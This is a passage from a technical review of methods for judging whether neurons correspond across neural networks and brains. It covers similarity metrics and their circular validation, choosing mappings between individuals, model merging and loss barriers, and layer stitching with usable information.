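All these tests assume in advance which differences matter. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion rests on human intuition and that models from different families may sometimes converge. If a convolutional network and a transformer learned the same features, a metric that detected this would do worse on the test. The fused similarities in the follow-up group all the self-supervised models together regardless of architecture, so one could argue that the original division into families was not the most natural one.

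The other tests have the same limitation. Layer identification assumes that layers at the same depth correspond. Ding and colleagues assume that only differences in function matter, and *ReSi* assumes that differences in training produce differences in the representation. Each assumption is reasonable for some purposes, but we cannot use any of them to determine whether two networks have the same neurons.

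Circularity is a bigger problem when the expected result is itself in dispute. Khosla and Williams motivated their brain comparison with two puzzling findings from earlier work. Models trained to classify objects predicted responses in the ventral stream, but also in visual areas associated with actions and social perception. Transformers predicted brain responses as well as convolutional networks did, even though the design of convolutional networks is partly based on the visual system. Khosla and Williams suggested that existing metrics might be too permissive. Soft matching favoured the ventral stream and the convolutional networks, and Khosla and Williams defended these conclusions as "in line with our intuitive understanding" of models and brains.

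But the earlier findings could also mean that the intuition is wrong. If we accept soft matching because it confirms that object classifiers best match the ventral stream, we can't use soft matching as evidence for that claim. We need independent evidence for the metric or the claim.

The comparison also changed the mapping's flexibility and direction at the same time. Linear regression predicted only the brain from the models, while soft matching is symmetric. Thobani and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same four models but ran the regression in both directions. Regression then separated the models more strongly than soft matching did. It may therefore have failed to separate them earlier more because it ran in only one direction than because it was too flexible.

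They found something similar for models with a training objective that encourages nearby artificial neurons to respond alike, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Regression from model to brain couldn't distinguish these from ordinary models, but one-to-one matching and regression in both directions could. Both favoured the same kind of model, and this agreement between a strict and a flexible method is more convincing than either result alone. However, stronger separation doesn't show that a ranking is correct, and Thobani and colleagues note that predicting a model from the brain may depend on how many neurons researchers have recorded.

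Even tests that use the same scans can give conflicting results. The follow-up to Wu and colleagues compared ten visual regions across four people and found that soft matching separated the regions better than linear prediction did. Thobani and colleagues compared seven areas from the same dataset and found the opposite. The two studies used different measures of separation and different kinds of regression. Thobani and colleagues penalised large weights, whereas the follow-up describes ordinary least squares, which predicts poorly when there are more voxels than images. The follow-up excluded its two CCA measures from this test because the large number of voxels inflated their scores, so linear prediction may have had a related problem.

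### Choosing the mapping that works between individuals

Thobani and colleagues proposed a criterion that relies less on such expectations. They choose the strictest set of mappings that still predicts as accurately as possible between individuals of the same kind. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other, so one-to-one matching is stricter than linear regression. They then use the chosen set to map from a model to a brain and from the brain to the model.

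They tested this idea on three populations:

| Population | Data | Most accurate of the practical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Networks from different seeds | 10,000 images | Inverting the softplus, then a linear mapping |
| 31 mice | 6 brain areas, 118 stimuli | An approximate version of the same method |
| People | 7 visual areas, 1,000 images | Linear regression with a penalty on large weights |

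Soft matching predicted worst in all three. In the human data, even sparse regression, which restricts the number of predictors only moderately, was less accurate than ordinary penalised regression.

Soft matching's low accuracy for the mice may partly reflect how few neurons researchers can record. Suppose two brains had the same 100,000 neurons, and we recorded a random 1,000 from each. Only about 1% of the recorded neurons would have their exact counterpart in the other sample. Soft matching would have to pair the rest with other neurons, while regression could still combine neurons that carry related information. The criterion would then select a flexible mapping even though the brains were identical neuron for neuron.

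This can't explain the result for artificial networks, where Thobani and colleagues compared all the channels at the centre of the image. There, one-to-one counterparts are missing or too inexact for accurate prediction. But their definition always puts accuracy ahead of strictness. If 40% of neurons had near-perfect partners and the rest corresponded to mixtures of neurons, the criterion would lead to a mapping that allows mixing, and the number of well-matched neurons would not affect the choice. Thobani and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, in which the linear part of the mapping may mix neurons only within limited groups.

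The criterion also assumes that the individuals in a population have the same mechanism. For two healthy mice, this is easier to defend than most of the assumptions behind the other tests. For networks trained from different seeds, it is often what we want to find out. If we choose a mapping to make two such networks similar, we can't conclude from its success that they are. We can, however, learn how much flexibility the mapping needs. If one-to-one matching predicted as well as regression, that would be strong evidence that the networks share neurons.

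Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, also compare individuals, but they do it to decide when a model is good enough. They measure the distances between the brains of different animals or people, and from the model to each brain. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. If the aim is to model the whole organism, the model also has to match behaviour.

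The statistical test is a weak requirement when there are few individuals. Three animals give three distances between brains and three from the model to the brains. A two-sided rank test on these six numbers can't produce a p-value below 0.1, so no model could fail it at the usual 5% level. The result would then depend on comparing the average distances directly.

By this standard, some older benchmarks leave little room for improvement. Feather and colleagues report that, on common recordings from macaque IT cortex, models predict neural responses about 90% as well as one animal's responses predict another's. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex, models still predict responses much less well than another animal's responses do.

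Feather and colleagues leave the choice of metric to the researcher, although they recommend the strictest mapping that suits the scientific question. For neuron matching, the test is mainly useful for providing a realistic upper reference point, just as shuffled inputs provide a lower one. Suppose soft matching gives 0.12 for shuffled inputs, 0.42 for two seeds of the same architecture and 0.36 for two different architectures. The score of 0.36 is 80% of the way from chance to the score for two seeds, so changing the architecture has reduced the match only slightly, even though 0.36 would look poor on its own.

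## Judging a matching by whether networks can be merged or joined with it

We can test a matching by using it to merge or join networks. If neuron 3 in one network corresponds to neuron 8 in another, we should be able to average the two, or replace one with the other, without harming performance. We measure performance by loss or accuracy on the original task, so we don't have to decide in advance which networks should be similar.

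### Merging step by step

Merging two networks A and B with the same architecture takes four steps:

1. Match the neurons in each hidden layer.
2. Reorder B's neurons to line up with A's, moving their incoming and outgoing weights along. B still computes the same function.
3. Average each weight in A with the weight in the same position in B.
4. Measure the loss of this average and of other mixtures of the two networks.

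The two-neuron network $f(x)=2\,\text{ReLU}(x)-3\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ from the discussion of permutation symmetry computes the same function as a copy with its neurons swapped. If we average the two networks without matching their neurons, both neurons get a bias of −½ and an outgoing weight of −½, so the merged network computes $-\text{ReLU}(x-½)$. At $x=2$ it outputs −1.5, while both originals output 1. If we undo the swap first, averaging returns the original network.

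For trained networks, researchers measure how far the loss rises on the straight line between the two sets of weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

$$B=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big(L(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B)-\big[\lambda L(\theta_A)+(1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\big]\Big)$$

This is the loss barrier. If it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

An imperfect matching also harms the merged network by shrinking the variance of its neurons' values. In the first layer, averaging the weights of two neurons averages their values before the nonlinearity. If both values have variance 1 and their correlation is $r$, the average has variance $(1+r)/2$, or 0.7 for $r=0.4$. Later layers then receive weaker signals than they did in training. Rescaling the neurons after merging can correct this, so results depend on whether researchers rescaled them.

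### Merging with one-to-one matching

Early work connected networks by curves instead of straight lines. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) matched neurons one-to-one by correlation, as Li and colleagues had done, then trained a curve of networks between A and the reordered B. On CIFAR-100, the worst network along the curve between two small convolutional networks was 53.2% accurate without matching and 57.7% with it, while the endpoints averaged 58.1%. For the much wider GoogLeNet, matching raised the lowest accuracy along the curve from 69.8% to 72.9%. These gains are modest partly because training the curve can make up for a poor matching.

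They also found that matching by the correlation of activations after the nonlinearity gave better curves than minimising squared distance. Searching for a better permutation, starting from the correlation matching, hardly changed the results.

Singh and Jaggi's OT Fusion, also from 2020, matches neurons by optimal transport and then averages the networks' weights. Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues note in *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) that this again gives a permutation when the layers have equal width. OT Fusion therefore goes beyond one-to-one matching only when the widths differ.

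Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, moved to straight lines and compared three ways of choosing the permutation. The first matches activations. The second ignores data and matches weights. If $w$ is a neuron's vector of incoming weights and $v$ its vector of outgoing weights, the score for pairing neuron $i$ in A with neuron $j$ in B is

$$S_{ij}=w_i^{A}\cdot w_j^{B}+v_i^{A}\cdot v_j^{B}$$

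after reordering B's neighbouring layers to fit A's. Each layer's best matching therefore depends on the matchings next to it. Finding the best combination is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight layers, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. The third method learns the permutation by minimising the merged network's loss, which is much slower.

All three methods gave a barrier of zero for simple networks on handwritten digits, and weight matching did so for very wide ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the barrier fell by 67%. Learning the permutation worked best, by a fairly small margin. Weight matching did about as well as activation matching, which is some evidence that neurons with similar tuning curves also have similar connections.

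A barrier that remains after matching doesn't prove that the neurons have no counterparts. ResNet-50 has about 10<sup>55,109</sup> equivalent orderings of its neurons, and Ainsworth and colleagues point out that failing to find a good ordering doesn't rule out that one exists. They also constructed networks that no reordering can connect without a barrier, although ordinary training would not produce them.

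### Matching rules compared on the same networks

Horoi and colleagues merged the same pairs of networks with several rules. This makes their results more useful than comparisons across papers. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over four merges:

| Method | VGG11, CIFAR-10 | VGG11, 8 times wider | ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | ResNet20, 8 times wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 87.3 | 88.2 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
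| Averaging without matching | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| One-to-one, by correlation | 54.4 | 62.6 | 28.8 | 72.9 |
| OT Fusion | 53.9 | 68.3 | 29.1 | 72.5 |
| One-to-one, by weights | 55.4 | 73.7 | 21.4 | 74.3 |
| ZipIt! | 52.9 | – | 25.3 | 72.5 |
| CCA Merge | 82.7 | 84.4 | 31.8 | 75.1 |

Any matching gives far higher merged accuracy than none. The ranking of the one-to-one methods changes from column to column, and in the first column they differ by less than the variation between merges. Merged accuracy depends more on the networks than on the matching rule, since widening the ResNet raises it by more than 40 points for every matching method, far more than switching between the one-to-one methods does.

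CCA Merge, Horoi and colleagues' method, does not require a one-to-one matching. It uses the pairs of weighted sums that canonical correlation analysis finds in the two networks to map B's activations onto A's axes, then applies the inverse map to B's next layer. In a ReLU layer, only reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons preserve what the network computes, so this mapping changes B's computation even before averaging. Horoi and colleagues accept this change because the merged networks are better.

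Their explanation is that features are spread over several neurons. One-to-one matching didn't pair 25–50% of A's neurons with their most correlated neuron in B. Each neuron in A typically had fairly strong correlations with several neurons in B, but none close to 1. This could happen because B divides features among neurons, but it would also happen if B had several near-copies of an imperfect match. CCA Merge's lead is much larger for VGG11 than for ResNet20. Horoi and colleagues describe correcting the shrinkage after averaging only for the ResNets, so part of the lead on VGG11 may come from CCA Merge causing less shrinkage.

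ZipIt!, by Stoica and others, relaxes the pairing differently, by pooling the neurons of both networks and merging similar ones, including neurons from the same network, until the desired number remains. Suppose A has neurons $a,a,b$ and B has $a,c,c$. One-to-one matching has to average each $c$ with an $a$ or $b$, whereas merging within networks can leave exactly $a$, $b$ and $c$. This should help most when the networks have learned different things. When Horoi and colleagues trained two networks on 50 different classes each, ZipIt! reached 55.1%, CCA Merge 46.6% and one-to-one matching by correlation 43.8%.

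When more than two networks are merged, the pairings between their neurons can be inconsistent. If we match networks B and C to A, each neuron in B gets an indirect partner in C. Under one-to-one matching, more than half of these indirect partners differed from the partners found by matching B and C directly. The triangle inequality doesn't prevent this, because it limits the distance between layers, not which neurons are paired. Anyone claiming that "the same neuron" occurs in many networks should therefore check that the pairings agree. When more than three VGG networks were merged, accuracy fell below 20% for every method except CCA Merge, which stayed around 80% with five networks.

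### Merging transformers

Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, because their residual stream allows a larger set of changes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the normalisation layers can be rewritten so that they only rescale the stream's vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. The network then computes the same function if all the weights that read from the stream or write to it absorb the same rotation.

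Theus and colleagues therefore allow one rotation of the residual stream, together with permutations of the MLP neurons and attention heads. They merged small vision transformers and small GPT-2-style language models trained from scratch. These are the loss barriers:

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging without matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
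| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned methods start from weight matching and adjust the transformations to lower the merged network's loss. This left the permutations of MLP neurons and heads essentially unchanged and mainly refined the rotation. On CIFAR-10, practically the same neuron matching can therefore give a barrier of 0.36 or zero, depending mainly on the rotation. A remaining barrier in a transformer can't be blamed on badly matched neurons until one has ruled out a poorly chosen rotation.

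The learned methods minimise the quantity that the test measures, so a barrier of zero shows only that a suitable transformation exists. Theus and colleagues also found that soft permutations, which let a neuron have several partners, can improve the merged network, although such permutations no longer preserve network B's function exactly.

Other papers extend alignment to larger and more varied models. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) develops weight matching for networks that send each input through only some of their parts. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) learns transformations for both networks instead of only one. This extra freedom makes merging easier but also makes a successful merge weaker evidence about individual neurons.

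### Wide networks that merge without a matching

The most serious problem for the merging test comes from Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* They widened networks far beyond the usual size and averaged them with and without weight matching. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the merged networks lost:

| Network and data | Width | No matching | Weight matching |
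|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Some of these differences are within the variation between merges, but matching clearly wasn't necessary. Accuracy also stayed high when they shuffled one network's neurons at random before averaging.

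A small example shows how this can happen. Let A use only its first neuron and B only its second, so that $f_A(x)=a\,\text{ReLU}(wx)$ and $f_B(x)=b\,\text{ReLU}(vx)$, with all other weights zero. Their average computes

$$\frac a2\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{wx}2\Big)+\frac b2\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{vx}2\Big)=\frac14\big(f_A(x)+f_B(x)\big)$$

The merged network runs both originals side by side and adds their outputs. Every active neuron is paired with a silent one, which is the worst possible matching, but the merge loses only the scale of the output. The scale affects the loss but not which class a classifier picks, so Ito and colleagues rescaled the outputs before measuring the barrier.

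They found that very wide trained networks approximate this situation. Only a small share of neurons are strongly active, these overlap little between networks, and one network's weights nearly cancel the other's activations. The effect depends on how the networks are trained, since large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 when weight decay was 0.0001 instead of 0.003.

This helps to explain how barriers between ResNet20 networks can fall to almost zero as width increases to 32 times the usual, even though Brown and colleagues found that the one-to-one match between such networks on CIFAR-10 hardly changed over that range. Wide networks can become easier to merge without their neurons becoming more alike. A merging experiment should therefore include a random permutation as a control, and only the improvement over that control counts as evidence for the matching.

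*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies how to merge two models so that their computations run nearly independently. For this goal, a good permutation keeps active neurons apart instead of pairing similar ones.

Some networks can also be merged without matching because their neurons already line up. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes earlier work that fixed some of each neuron's weights in advance, so neurons were no longer interchangeable, and then connected separately trained networks directly. Such networks could help test matching rules, since neurons with the same index should often be the right partners.

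### Stitching one network into another

Stitching joins two networks, A and B, without averaging their weights. We run an input through the early layers of A, convert the activations with a fitted map called a stitcher, and feed the result into the later layers of B. Both networks stay frozen. If the combined network is about as accurate as B alone, A's layer provides what B's later layers need for the task.

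Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, explain what this measures. The usable information in a layer $Z$ about a label $Y$ is the amount by which $Z$ lowers the best achievable prediction loss, given a limited family $V$ of predictors:

$$I_V(Z\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid Z)$$

$H_V$ is the lowest cross-entropy loss that a predictor in $V$ can reach, without $Z$ as input in the first term and with it in the second. The measure excludes information that no predictor in $V$ can extract.

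Suppose A's layer has two independent neurons $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Together they determine the label, but no linear predictor has lower cross-entropy than guessing, so the linearly usable information is zero. B's layer has a single neuron $r$ equal to the label, and B predicts 1 if $r$ is above ½.

A linear stitcher from A to B gets at most three of the four combinations of $p$ and $q$ right. From B to A, setting $p=r$ and $q=0$ always makes A's later layers give the right answer. Stitching is therefore asymmetric here, and Almudévar and Ortega recommend testing both directions and taking the lower score. A nonlinear stitcher works perfectly in both directions, even though the layers don't contain the same information, since no map can recover $p$ and $q$ from $r$.

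They prove more generally that if each of two layers can be reconstructed exactly from the other with the allowed maps, and the family of allowed maps also contains all combinations of its maps, then each layer can replace the other in any task derived from the input. Similar representations are therefore sufficient for similar function but not necessary, since two layers can both contain the information a task requires and differ in everything else.

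The experiments cover 58 image classifiers and 12,459 comparisons between layers. Stitching often worked clearly better in one direction than in the other. As the similarity of two representations approached 1, the chance that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1, but many pairs with low similarity passed this test too. Stitching scores on CIFAR-100 were also almost always higher for its 20 broad categories than for its 100 classes, so stitching is a more lenient test when the task is easier. The experiments did not include transformers or stitching between networks of different types.

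Stitching can succeed even when individual neurons do not correspond. A linear stitcher can undo any rotation of the neuron axes, and a stitcher fitted to the labels may produce only a few activation patterns that B happens to classify correctly, as with $p=r$ and $q=0$. One could test a neuron matching by reordering the neurons according to it, letting the stitcher only rescale them, and comparing the accuracy with that of an unrestricted linear stitcher.

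### Similar outputs from different activations

Merging and stitching judge networks by their outputs, but nearly identical outputs don't guarantee similar activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* examines models that give each possible output $y$ a probability based on the last layer's activations $f(x)$ and a vector $g(y)$:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)$$

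Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two of them assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map must relate their activations. The paper proves that this is not guaranteed when the probabilities are only almost the same.

For example, suppose each feature in the earlier table with four features and two neurons is a class, and $g(y)$ is that class's own activations multiplied by 10. Both networks then give the correct class a probability of 0.9999. They differ only in which wrong class gets a probability of about two in a billion instead of one in 22,000. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between their output distributions, is about 0.0005 and approaches zero as the factor of 10 increases.

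The activations don't change with this factor, so one-to-one matching still scores 0.5 and linear regression still explains half the variance. Even a linear stitcher with an added constant gets at most three of the four classes right. A nonlinear stitcher gets all four, so our judgment of these two networks depends on which maps we allow.

The paper reports a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, some of which performed about equally well but had clearly dissimilar representations. It also defines a stricter distance based on log probabilities, which distinguishes probabilities of two in a billion and one in 22,000. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and the layer has $M$ neurons, the dissimilarity of the representations, up to a linear map, is at most $2M\varepsilon$. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and also had more similar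 representations.
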